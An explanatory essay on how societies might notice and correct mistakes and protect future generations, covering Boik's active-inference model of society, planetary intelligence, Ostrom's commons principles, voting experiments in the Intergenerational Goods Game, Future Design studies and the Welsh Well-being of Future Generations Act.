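Countries that gave up the right to leave a world government would need to be very confident that it could notice and correct its mistakes. Some researchers have tried to work out what would enable a whole society to do this well. John Boik starts from a theory of how living things stay alive, and the astrobiologists who write about planetary intelligence start from the history of the Earth. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom started from villages that had shared pastures and water for centuries without ruining them.

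### A society as an organism

In *Science-Driven Societal Transformation, Part I* (2020), Boik, of Oregon State University, describes a society as a superorganism, a group of organisms that behaves in some ways like a single one. Its economy, government, courts, health services, schools and research bodies serve as its nervous system. He holds that the built-in purpose of every organism, and of every society, is to reach and keep *vitality*. A society's vitality, in his sense, includes the condition of its members, its surroundings and the wider living world, so the term is close in meaning to "thriving".

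No one can foresee every situation a society will face, so Boik uses *active inference* instead of a fixed list of targets. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed this theory to explain how living things perceive and act. In this theory, an organism has a model of its world that predicts what it will sense, and it expects to find itself in conditions that keep it alive. When it senses something else, it can revise the model or change the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat, and if they are still cold, learns that this weather needs a heavier one.

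The theory measures the *surprise* of an observation as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the organism's model gave it. An observation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. Calculating surprise exactly is usually too hard, because many hidden causes could have produced an observation. The organism therefore reduces *free energy*, which is surprise plus a penalty for errors in its best guess about those causes. The penalty is never negative, so surprise can't exceed free energy. When the organism plans, it looks for actions that would leave little gap between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers, and little ambiguity in what it will observe.

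Suppose the valley authority counts young fish every year and expresses its preference for a good count by giving it a probability of 90 per cent. It predicts an 80 per cent chance of a good count if it keeps the wetland and a 30 per cent chance if it drains it. The count is equally reliable either way, so the choice depends only on the gap between the predicted and preferred probabilities. The usual measure of this gap is the sum of *q* ln(*q*/*p*) over the possible outcomes, where *q* is the predicted probability and *p* the preferred one. The gap is 0.04 for keeping the wetland and 1.03 for draining it, so the authority keeps it. But if the people who wrote its charter had wanted dry fields, and had given a good fish count a probability of only 10 per cent, the gap would be 1.36 for keeping the wetland and 0.15 for draining it, and the authority would drain it.

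Active inference explains how to pursue a preference and learn along the way, but somebody still has to supply the preference. Animals get theirs largely from evolution, because those that didn't avoid freezing left few descendants. Societies have no such reliable source. Some ancient empires lasted for centuries on slave labour, so a society that lasts is not necessarily good for its members. Boik avoids equating the two by including members' wellbeing in his definition of vitality, which is a moral choice rather than a biological finding.

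Reducing uncertainty can also be a poor guide. A drained field is easier to predict than a marsh, and German foresters made their trees easier to count by planting spruce in rows. Critics of Friston's theory ask why an organism that avoids surprise doesn't sit in a dark room for ever. His defenders reply that an animal expects food and company, so it would find the dark room very surprising. That is a good answer for animals, but it assumes that the right expectations already exist.

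### Clubs, measurements and a simulated county

Boik (2020), in *Science-Driven Societal Transformation, Part II*, proposes what a society should measure and how to test new systems. A society should track its *essential variables*, those that matter most to its vitality. He thinks nobody can know exactly what these are, so he would statistically combine many ordinary measurements, such as soil quality, illness, income and energy use, into a few estimates. Some readings would arrive hourly. The society would also forecast its own condition and record the accuracy of its forecasts, so that a failed forecast could serve as a warning.

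The statistical step is risky because methods that condense many measurements usually pick out whatever varies most, or varies together. They can miss something vital that barely varies until it collapses, as the valley's fishery did after 20 stable years.

Boik would test new systems in volunteer *clubs* of about 1,000 people, who would still live under ordinary laws and use ordinary money alongside the club's own arrangements. Computer models and laboratory studies would come first. A trial would then run in two-year phases, with a bond or something similar to cover members' losses, and the community would decide after the first phase whether to continue. Successful clubs would multiply and form networks. Boik estimates the initial cost at perhaps less than $10 million a year and hopes for nearly global change within 50 years, with the first ten spent mainly on research and early trials.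 To grow from a single club of 1,000 at the end of that decade to 4 billion people 40 years later, membership would have to double about every 22 months.

The method is more cautious than the word "transformation" suggests, and Popper might have approved of much of it. A failed club would harm few people, members could leave, and several designs could run at once. But when Boik wrote in 2020, nobody was operating or testing such a system.

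The main evidence is a simulation that Boik published in 2014, based on census data from Lane County, Oregon. It follows 100,000 imaginary adults for 28 years. They can join a club that issues a local currency, the token, and pays members partly in tokens and partly in dollars. Members must contribute to a common fund, but they vote with their contributions on which businesses and projects it supports. The club raises its minimum income every year until each member family receives about 110,000 tokens and dollars, whether or not anyone in it has a job, which is roughly what a family at the 90th percentile earned at the start. By the end, 90 per cent of the population has joined and no member is poor. A second run, which began with 30 per cent unemployment, reached the same income.

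These results follow closely from the assumptions. Boik chose the settings to show that equal incomes and full employment were possible, and every family that joined gained money by doing so. The model also assumes that a token buys as much as a dollar and that there is no inflation. In a real county, shopkeepers might refuse tokens, or the extra money might push up prices. The simulation is a useful check that the payments add up, but it doesn't track the environment or any part of wellbeing beyond income and work.

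One of the journal's referees complained that the opening paper did not explain which parts of the present system malfunction or what to do about them. Boik replied that he was laying a foundation for judging whether one system is fitter than another. His reply is fair but incomplete, because a voter choosing between a club and a better-run town council would need the answers the referee wanted.

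### When would a planet be intelligent?

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, apply the idea of collective intelligence to the whole Earth. They define planetary intelligence as gaining and using collective knowledge on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet's connected systems work. They build on the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable through feedbacks with its air, water and rock. Frank and colleagues describe four stages:

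- **Immature biosphere.** Life exists but has too little influence on the air and rock to shape the planet. The Earth was at this stage in the Archean eon, which ended about 2.5 billion years ago.
- **Mature biosphere.** Life changes the whole planet, for instance by filling the air with oxygen, and its feedbacks may help to keep conditions stable.
- **Immature technosphere.** Technology pushes the planet into new states, but nobody steers it for the health of the civilisation that produces it. This is the Earth today.
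- **Mature technosphere.** A civilisation deliberately adjusts these feedbacks so that it and the biosphere remain stable and productive. Nobody knows of an example.

The environmental group Globaia notes that the paper gives five properties of planetary intelligence. It emerges from the interactions of many parts; those parts form networks; the networks carry information that helps the whole survive; they adapt as conditions change; and the whole maintains itself. Today's technosphere most clearly fails to maintain itself, because it damages the climate and ecosystems it depends on.

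Frank and colleagues call the response to the ozone crisis a "nascent" case of planetary intelligence. Scientists discovered that industrial gases called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. The knowledge and the result were both global, but individuals and governments made the decisions, so Frank and colleagues don't call this full planetary intelligence. They don't explain what a decision by the planet itself would look like, so it is hard to know when a society has reached the last stage.

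A reply in the science review Inference objects that living things survive in too many different ways to rank whole biospheres on one scale of intelligence, and that maturity in nature leads to ageing and death, not to a permanent steady state. If mature technospheres commonly last for billions of years, astronomers might expect to have seen signs of one. The reply compares the lack of signs to a bucket of seawater, where finding no fish is weak evidence that the sea has none, but finding no viruses would be good evidence that it has no viruses. The lack of signs therefore counts heavily against mature technospheres only if they tend to spread between stars.

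Planetary intelligence is mainly a description. The University of Rochester reports that the researchers call it a thought experiment, and they intend it partly as a guide for astronomers looking for technology on other planets. They also admit that the idea is partly aspirational. Walker develops this aspiration in *Planetary Intelligence*, an essay for a general audience, where she calls for automated systems that monitor the environment and technology over decades or centuries. Her editor notes that the essay deliberately avoids specific policies, so a government that agreed with it would still have to decide which institutions to create and whom they should answer to.

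### Are people like cells?

The members of a society often want incompatible things, as the valley's farmers and fishers do, even though comparing a society to an organism makes a common purpose seem natural. Telling the farmers and fishers that the valley's purpose is vitality doesn't settle which of them should lose out. Even Boik's simulated club leaves some people worse off, since the richest families don't join and he expects their incomes to fall towards the members' level in the long run.

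Levin treats multicellular life as nature's most striking example of cooperation, and his account also helps to explain why people find it hard to copy. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour helping another at a loss to oneself when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's loss, *b* is the recipient's gain and *r* is how closely the two are related. The value of *r* is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and close to zero for strangers in a city. In ants and bees, sisters with the same father have an *r* of 3/4, and most females work for the colony without breeding. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg and have an *r* of about 1, so a skin cell that dies for the body loses almost nothing in evolutionary terms.

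People cooperate with strangers through customs, laws and punishments. Levin warns that these can also preserve bad arrangements, because a group may keep punishing people for breaking a rule long after it has stopped doing any good. Such customs can then collapse quickly, as foot-binding did in China. In models of moving animals, a few leaders can steer a large group to a bad place as easily as to a good one. Levin hopes people will develop a "multicellular state of mind" that includes all humanity, perhaps by treating extinction as a common enemy, but he doesn't claim that evolution will produce it.

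Walker is more confident, and expects planetary intelligence to be the next great evolutionary transition, after those that produced many-celled bodies and human societies. *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024) reviews research that treats human society as a partial or unfinished transition of this sort. One proposed cause is cultural group selection, in which groups with more effective customs outlast or absorb others. The Earth has no rival planets, so this process can't select for a well-run one. Another proposal is selection by persistence, in which unstable arrangements collapse until a stable one appears. That might explain how the biosphere became stable, but our civilisation could be one of the arrangements that collapse.

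Frank and colleagues recognise that what sustains a collective may differ from what its members prefer, and they cite Arrow's theorem in support. But the theorem is about the difficulty of combining members' preferences, and is no evidence that a planet has interests of its own.

Boik acknowledges conflict too. He wants systems that reward cooperation, and he compares groups that expand at everyone else's expense to cancer. Officials could easily misuse that comparison. A body protects itself by killing abnormal cells, but a society that treated objectors the same way would silence the people most likely to report its mistakes. Boik's clubs carry less of this risk because members can leave and move their money away from projects they dislike.

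### Ostrom's principles

Ostrom assumed that people who share a resource have conflicting interests. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities' long-lasting arrangements for managing pastures, forests and irrigation with others that had failed. The youngest of the long-lasting ones was over 100 years old and the oldest was over 1,000.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a regulation of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed with their hay through the winter. The local official who fined rule-breakers kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce the rule.

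The detailed rules differed from place to place, but Ostrom found eight features that the lasting systems tended to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in line with what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
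5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small organisations sit within bigger ones.

Ostrom found that first fines were often far too small to deter a purely selfish person. If a fisher gains 100 by exceeding a quota and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must be more than 500 for cheating to lose money on average. She argued that many people will follow a rule as long as others do, so a small fine can work by reminding the offender and reassuring everyone else that someone is watching.

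Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás examined 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found that the evidence supported Ostrom's principles well. They recommended splitting three of them in two, for instance to separate monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) analysed 69 cases in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* and found that clear limits on who may use a resource matter more for resources that move, such as fish, while monitoring matters more for those that stay put, such as forests. It was important everywhere that rules suited local conditions and that what people took was in fair balance with what they gave. Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues (2011) studied 130 jointly managed fisheries and found that good leadership, which is not on Ostrom's list,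 was the strongest predictor of success.

Nobody assigned these rules to villages at random, so groups whose members already trusted one another may have found it easier both to adopt the rules and to succeed. The studies also mostly judge success by the condition of the resource and its users, so a village that managed its fishery well could count as a success even if it killed all the herons that ate the fish.

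### Who sets the goal, and what corrects it

| | Boik's clubs | Planetary intelligence | Ostrom's commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Boik proposes vitality; members choose targets and projects | The researchers assume a stable, productive civilisation and biosphere | The users |
| What corrects mistakes | Measurements, failed forecasts, members who leave or move their money | Global knowledge of human impacts, through institutions that nobody has specified | Users who see the resource shrink, monitors, local courts, changes to the rules |
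| Evidence | Simulations of money and jobs; no trial by 2020 | The Earth's history, with the ozone response as a partial example | Communities that lasted for centuries, and later reviews of dozens of cases |

Ostrom's work has by far the best evidence and the most modest aim. Her villagers usually wanted to keep a pasture or canal in use, and they could see for themselves when it was failing. People not yet born have no vote in any of these arrangements, although a farmer in Törbel who expected his grandchildren to use the same meadow had a personal reason to protect it. Boik's clubs could test whether a community can pursue a broader goal and still see when it is failing. It would be sensible for the first clubs to start with Ostrom's principles as their rules, and Boik lists those principles among the ideas that designers could use.

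### From a village to a planet

Ostrom's last principle leads to *polycentric governance*, in which many partly independent decision-making bodies govern together. Her husband Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, described American cities this way in 1961. Reformers at the time wanted to merge each city's overlapping towns and agencies into one government. The three argued that different services work best at different scales, and that separate bodies can cooperate, compete and settle disputes without a single authority over them all.

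Elinor Ostrom studied an example beneath Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping groundwater so fast that seawater was seeping in. The users formed an association and negotiated limits, which a court made binding. A state official reported how much each user pumped. Voters created a new district that taxed pumping to pay for refilling the basin, and the county's flood-control agency injected fresh water along the coast to hold back the sea. If one of these bodies made a mistake, the others could notice and object. The arrangement was slow and expensive to negotiate, and it relied on courts that could compel people to obey.

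The planet has no such court. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues listed other reasons why local lessons may not carry over. Global resources have far more users, who have less culture in common. Global problems affect one another and change faster, which leaves less time to learn from mistakes. A treaty generally binds only the countries that consent to it. If each of 195 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a rule, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 14 per cent. There is also only one Earth to experiment on, so people can't compare results as they could across a thousand villages.

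In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), Ostrom argued that cities, regions and firms should act without waiting for a perfect treaty. A city that cuts traffic pollution, for example, gets cleaner air even if others do nothing. She acknowledged that some would still benefit from others' efforts without contributing, and that strict rules in one place could push polluting factories to another. People can also learn what works from many small efforts, but together those efforts may not cut emissions enough.

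The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone came closer to applying her principles worldwide. Countries report what they produce and use, while scientists monitor the ozone layer. Members restrict trade in the harmful gases with countries outside the treaty, and a fund helps poorer countries comply. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on gases already covered, and the change then binds every member, which partly avoids the problem of unanimous consent. Every country in the United Nations has joined. Of the problems that more than 1,500 scientists warned about in 1992, Boik counts only ozone depletion as successfully addressed. It was unusually manageable because relatively few companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. Carbon dioxide is harder to limit because it comes from sources as varied as power stations, farms, ships and kitchen stoves, and many of the people who would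 have to change have no cheap alternative yet.

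## Under what rules do groups protect those who come after them?

The Montreal Protocol can bind even countries that voted against a tighter limit. Experiments with small groups suggest that binding dissenters matters a great deal when the people who benefit will come later and can't return the favour. Researchers have also tried asking some or all of a group's members to think like people of the future, without changing the group's rules.

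### A pool that five people can empty

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) introduced the *Intergenerational Goods Game*, which they ran online with players in the United States. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, which are worth money. Each player takes between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average.

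A generation that stops at 50 units gives up half the money it could have taken, and later generations have no way to repay it. But if every generation stops at 50, together they earn an average of 250 units per game, compared with 100 if the first generation takes everything.

In 20 of the games, players chose how much to take, and 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Yet of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only 4 still had a pool. Two had one in the third generation, and none did in the fourth. In most of the groups that emptied their pool, only a minority of players were greedy.

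If each player has a 68 per cent chance of taking a fair share, all five will do so only about 15 per cent of the time. A group can survive one player taking 20, but only if the other four are unusually generous and average 7.5.

### Why a median vote protects the pool

In another 20 games, each of the five players proposed an amount for everyone, and all of them received the *median* proposal, the middle one by size. In every game, the pool lasted until the end.

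Suppose three players want 10 units each and two want 20. If they choose freely, they take 70 in total and the pool is gone. If they vote and each takes the median of 10, the total is 50 and the pool refills. Voting therefore preserves the pool with three considerate players instead of five. With 68 per cent of people willing to limit what they take, a group of five will have at least three such players about 81 per cent of the time.

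That would still have lost some pools. The vote did better because it also changed what people chose. 88 per cent proposed a fair share, which raises the chance of a considerate majority to about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues attribute the change to *conditional cooperators*, people who will make a sacrifice if others do too. Such a player has to trust all four of the others under free choice, but needs only two to agree with her under the vote. The vote also prevents anyone in her group from ending up richer than she does by being greedy.

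The vote gives selfish players no reason to protect the pool, because all the benefits go to later groups, so they vote for 20. They would vote for restraint in a game where their own group shared the benefits, because the vote would stop everyone else from overusing the resource. In this game, a median vote works only when most voters care somewhat about their successors. If most don't, adding voters makes the pool less likely to survive, as with Condorcet's majorities.

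How many people are willing to hold back depends partly on how much they must give up. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit from 50 units to 30, so that a fair share was 6 of a possible 20, the proportion of generations that preserved the pool under voting fell from 100 to 71 per cent. Lowering the chance of another generation from 80 to 60 per cent reduced the proportion to 89 per cent. Both results were still far above the 6 per cent under free choice.

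### When some people are outside the vote

Hauser and colleagues also tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. The other two did not learn the result and took whatever they liked. If the three voters settle on 10 units each, only 20 units remain before the group reaches the limit, and either of the other two can take them all. Considerate players know this, so they have less reason to hold back.

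This *partial voting* preserved 70 per cent of pools in the first generation, but a pool lasts only if every later generation preserves it too. Hauser and colleagues simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from their players' real decisions. After 15 generations, 1.5 per cent of pools remained under partial voting and 84 per cent under full voting. Differences in reliability compound over generations because one failure is permanent. A pool with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each generation has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving 15 of them, while one with a 76 per cent chance has less than a 2 per cent chance.

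Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified and Canada later left. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how hard it is to bind everyone to the vote. In the experiment, the researchers imposed the result on all five players at no cost. The herders and irrigators Ostrom studied needed monitors and fines to hold everyone to their rules.

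Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones tended to score higher on an index of energy sustainability, though they accept that this is only a correlation. The index also rewards cheap and reliable energy, which mainly benefits people alive now, but the pattern was similar for its environmental part alone.

### When nobody knows the limit

Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could safely take, but the valley authority would not know how many hectares it could drain before the fishery failed. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units. They told some groups the exact limit and others only that it lay between 30 and 50. In each condition, some groups voted and others chose freely.

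With voting, groups refilled the pool 88 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 85 per cent when they didn't. Under free choice, they refilled it 17 and 23 per cent of the time, respectively. The experiment had only ten pools in each condition, so an unlucky grouping of players could have changed these results. Balmford and colleagues therefore regrouped the players' decisions at random thousands of times.

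| Rule in the simulations | Pools refilled, known limit | Pools refilled, uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 19% | 8% |
| Free choices, counted afterwards as if they were votes | 33% | 56% |
| Median vote | 90% | 78% |

Voting helps by leading people to propose less and by ignoring extreme proposals. The middle row shows the second effect alone. It uses the decisions of people who thought they were choosing only for themselves, but gives everyone in the group the median. When people knew the limit, this saved few extra pools, and most of the benefit of voting came from people proposing less. When they didn't know it, their choices were more scattered, and most of the benefit came from ignoring the extremes. For example, five players who want 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20 units would take 52 in total, but giving each of them the median of 8 keeps the total at 40.

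Balmford and colleagues conclude that voting sustains cooperation even when the limit is uncertain. That is right compared with free choice, but the drop from 90 to 78 per cent compounds over generations. At those rates, about 36 per cent of pools would last ten generations with a known limit and about 9 per cent with an uncertain one. A group could be sure of protecting its successors only by planning for the lowest possible limit, 30 units, which would usually mean giving up money unnecessarily.

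Most democracies elect people to decide, rather than letting citizens vote on quantities and applying the median. Balmford and colleagues warn that electing representatives can lead to less cooperation than having no vote, citing an experiment by Milinski and colleagues (2016) in which elected representatives decided for their electorates. One possible reason is that people who would accept a limit themselves still prefer a representative who bargains hard for them. Balmford and colleagues also cite evidence that voters undervalue policies whose benefits come indirectly, through changes in how other people behave. The success of median voting is therefore not evidence that parliaments will protect future generations.

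### Giving future people a voice

Voting protects future generations only if enough voters already care about them. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed *Future Design*, a set of methods meant to make people care more. In the best-known method, some participants play the role of an *imaginary future generation* and argue on behalf of people who will live later.

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first experiment to test whether groups protect later groups more when one member represents them. Groups of three students in Japan had ten minutes to choose between two options. The selfish option paid the group 900 yen more, but reduced what every later group could earn by 900 yen. Groups chose the sustainable option 28 per cent of the time when no one represented later groups, and 60 per cent of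 the time when the researchers asked one member to negotiate for them. That member shared in the group's earnings like everyone else, so had no financial reason to take the role seriously. The other two members also came to favour the sustainable option more.

The effect is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 60 groups came from only 12 sequences, and each group could see the choices of earlier groups in its sequence, so one selfish choice may have encouraged the next. The students may also have been trying to please the researchers who gave them the role.

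Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tested a method for people deciding alone. Some of the 97 participants first imagined belonging to the next generation and wrote down what they wanted the present one to choose, then chose as members of the present generation. All participants made decisions in 36 situations, only one of which counted for money. Those who had imagined themselves in the future chose the sustainable option 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for the rest.

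That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the nearly 3,500 decisions were independent, but each person made several of them. When Shahen and colleagues compared people instead of decisions, the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.072, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the exercise had no effect). But the people who did the exercise happened to be less generous to begin with, and a model that adjusted for this estimated the effect at about 16 percentage points. The exercise helped most when the resource was close to running out.

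Neither method has worked equally well everywhere. Shahen and colleagues write that the imaginary future person failed with members of the public in Bangladesh, but Kuo and colleagues report that the same line of research found a significant effect in rural areas and little effect in cities.

Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) object in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* that asking participants to play future people invites them to give answers that make them look good. In a survey experiment in Sweden, they told half of their 1,615 participants roughly how many descendants each would have over the next 250 years, and asked them to divide imaginary resources among people living today and in 2100, 2300 and 2500. These participants then rated four climate policies that would make flights, food, fuel and clothes more expensive. Their support was about 0.4 points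 higher on a 10-point scale than that of people who rated the policies first. Nobody asked them to represent anyone while they rated the policies, which reduced the pressure to look good, so this modest effect may be a better guide than the larger ones from role-play.

### Carbon taxes and water bills

Kuo and colleagues tried the method on a real political question, whether Taiwan should tax carbon. In an online survey of 950 people, they asked about half to imagine taking a time machine to 2050 and to describe the air, the scenery and people's lives there. They then told this group that they had returned as representatives of future generations. Everyone in the survey compared four carbon taxes with no tax. The exercise raised the chance of choosing a tax by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the tax. For three of the four taxes, it had more effect on people with higher incomes.

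Some of these taxes would have required very little sacrifice. All four would have added NT$11,000 a year to each person's electricity bill, but the most popular would also have returned NT$80,000 to each person and, according to the researchers' economic model, increased the country's output by 4.6 per cent. The least popular would have sent all the money to the treasury and reduced output. Most people who had not done the exercise preferred no tax to this one, so support for it is a better test of willingness to pay, and the exercise still raised that support by about 13 points.

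The cause of the rise is less clear. The comparison group went straight to the policies without writing anything, while the other group spent time picturing a changed climate and also read a reminder that present emissions affect the future. A comparison group that wrote about the climate today would have helped to show whether speaking for future people adds anything. Participants also received the same small voucher whatever they chose, and their choices did not raise their electricity bills.

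Japanese towns and cities have used Future Design to plan services that people pay for. In the studies that Kuo and colleagues review, policymakers in one municipality who took the role of future people produced markedly different visions of their water supply in 2050. A large survey found that the exercise made residents more willing to accept higher water charges, especially if they were pessimistic about the future. The method suits decisions about water pipes because pipes last for decades, and a council that postpones repairs leaves later residents to pay for them. The city of Suita used the method to imagine a low-carbon society. But most of this research records what people proposed or said they would accept, which may differ from what they would do when they had to pay.

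Some studies have found no effect. Kuo and colleagues discuss one in which imagining the future did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether the organisations addressed present air pollution or future climate change. They suggest this was because participants only pictured the future and did not speak for the people in it.

*Time preference and intergenerational attitudes on climate change* (Qin, Zeng and Que, 2025) provides some evidence against that explanation. In its online experiment in China, participants took an imaginary trip to the future, wrote a letter to someone living in 2060, or made a request on behalf of future people before returning to the present. Analysed together, the three exercises had no significant effect on the climate attitudes of the 965 people in the final sample. Combining them could have hidden a benefit from the request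 exercise. Still, if any of the exercises worked reliably, a sample of that size should probably have shown some effect.

### Do citizens' assemblies lengthen horizons?

A *citizens' assembly* brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lot, to hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Its members don't face re-election and have more time to study a problem than most voters do. Supporters therefore hope assemblies will give more weight to the future than parliaments do.

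The record of climate assemblies is mixed. In 2017, 80 per cent of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly said they were willing to pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon, provided the revenue went towards cutting emissions and the poorest households were exempt. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020 after protests over fuel tax, made 149 proposals, but none to increase the carbon tax.

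Neither case shows how much the assembly changed people's time horizons. People who agree to give up several weekends to discuss climate change may care more about it than those who decline. Members also hear evidence, meet people unlike themselves and know that the public is watching, and any of these could affect their views. If they come to support a policy whose benefits arrive later, a longer time horizon is only one possible explanation.

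An online experiment in Japan comes closer to isolating the effect of thinking about the future in a group. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, asked 153 people to deliberate about the country's rice policy. The options ranged from accepting that people will eat less rice to rebuilding the whole system around rice. They report that taking the viewpoint of future people moved participants from the status quo towards fundamental change. Even in this experiment, only 499 of the 9,511 people who answered the first survey were of the right age and willing to take part.

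Kuo and colleagues recommend adding an imaginary future generation to citizens' assemblies on climate policy. Their participants answered alone, mostly on mobile phones, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would last through a weekend of argument with people who oppose the tax. Organisers could find out by running several assemblies on the same question and randomly choosing which ones include people who speak for the future.

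An assembly with a long horizon would also need influence over people who never attended it. Governments can usually ignore its advice, as the two outsiders in Hauser's game could ignore the vote. Ireland's government did later plan a series of carbon tax increases, but it needed parliament to approve them.

### Small stakes, near successors and shared tastes

In the Intergenerational Goods Game, players could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, so taking 20 units instead of 10 gained them about 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments with stakes about ten times higher have found similar generosity. But those stakes are still only a few dollars, and a valley farmer who gives up a field may lose much of a year's income. Their own results suggest that support for restraint falls as it becomes more expensive. They also excluded the many people who failed a test of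 the rules, whereas real electorates include such people.

Successors in these experiments also arrive soon. In the Japanese laboratory game, students in the waiting room could see the people who would play after them. The valley authority's successors will live up to 200 years later, and people seem to care less about those who are further in the future. Agneman's participants gave the most to people alive today and less to each later generation. The money was imaginary, so the decline could be steeper with real money.

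Later people may also seem like strangers because they belong to another group. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) divided 1,393 online participants into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant then chose between a selfish option and a sustainable one that left more for a later player. Fifty-eight per cent chose the sustainable option when they believed this player belonged to their own group, 49 per cent when they did not know the player's group, and 41 per cent when they believed the player belonged to the other group. A second study, with imaginary payments, found the same pattern among Japanese participants whose successors were Japanese, Chinese or of unknown nationality.

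If a shared taste in painting can change people's choices by this much, residents may be less willing to protect a wetland for newcomers than for their own descendants. The valley's population in year 200 could include many families who have not yet moved there.

Everyone in these games also agrees that more money is better for the next group than less. The median vote relies on this kind of agreement. It can't settle a dispute like the one among the valley's farmers, townspeople and fishers, because there is no middle option.

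Someone who speaks for future residents faces the same difficulty. In the original Future Design game, the representative only had to ask the group to leave more money. In the rice experiment, Nakagawa and colleagues had to decide what would count as a good result in 2053. One of their four criteria was whether Japan had kept its rice culture, which people living then may not value.

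## What have public guardians for future people and for nature achieved?

A few governments have created a permanent job speaking for people not yet born, which volunteers in the experiments did for an afternoon. Wales has the most elaborate arrangement, and auditors, a parliamentary committee and its commissioners have all reported on its first decade. Israel and Hungary gave their guardians more power to delay other people's decisions, but both guardians lost that power within about five years.

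### The Welsh Act

The National Assembly for Wales' *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to do as much as they can towards seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, that has cohesive communities, and that has a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. They must also meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act sets out five ways of doing this: thinking long-term, preventing problems, considering how objectives affect one another, collaborating, and involving the public.

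Each body sets its own objectives to help meet the goals. Ministers publish national indicators, such as healthy life expectancy, but other bodies don't have to use them to monitor their own work. A council can therefore meet all its objectives while the national indicators get worse.

Welsh ministers also appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, whose duties include acting as a "guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they take account of the long term, require information from them and publish recommendations. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or decides to address the problem another way. It must publish a reply in every case, and give reasons if it refuses. The Act gives the commissioner no power to stop or delay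 a project.

If the valley were in Wales, the commissioner could obtain the authority's forecasts for the drainage scheme and recommend keeping the wetland. The authority could publicly reply that it needed the income, and then go ahead with the drainage.

The commissioner has used the power of review sparingly. One review, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021), examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services. Money is one obstacle, because accounting rules stop the office from carrying over reserves to pay for reviews. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, called this restriction unacceptable. It suggested that the Senedd, not the government, should appoint and fund the commissioner, since the government is among the bodies the commissioner reviews.

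Campaigners told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets had failed. Caer Smyth, a legal scholar, thought judges might enforce some of its duties, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But these duties concern how a body reaches a decision, so a council that considered the long term and then chose the short term might well win in court. The committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal cases. Several health and environmental officials preferred the present system because they feared that legal threats would make public bodies concentrate on protecting themselves.

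### Decisions credited to the Act

In the best-known case, the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport in 2019. It would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, an area of protected wetland. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed the road at the public inquiry, but the government had argued there that it complied with the Act, and the inspector recommended building it. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage as reasons for cancelling it. The Act helped Howe to make her case, but Drakeford might have reached the same decision without it.

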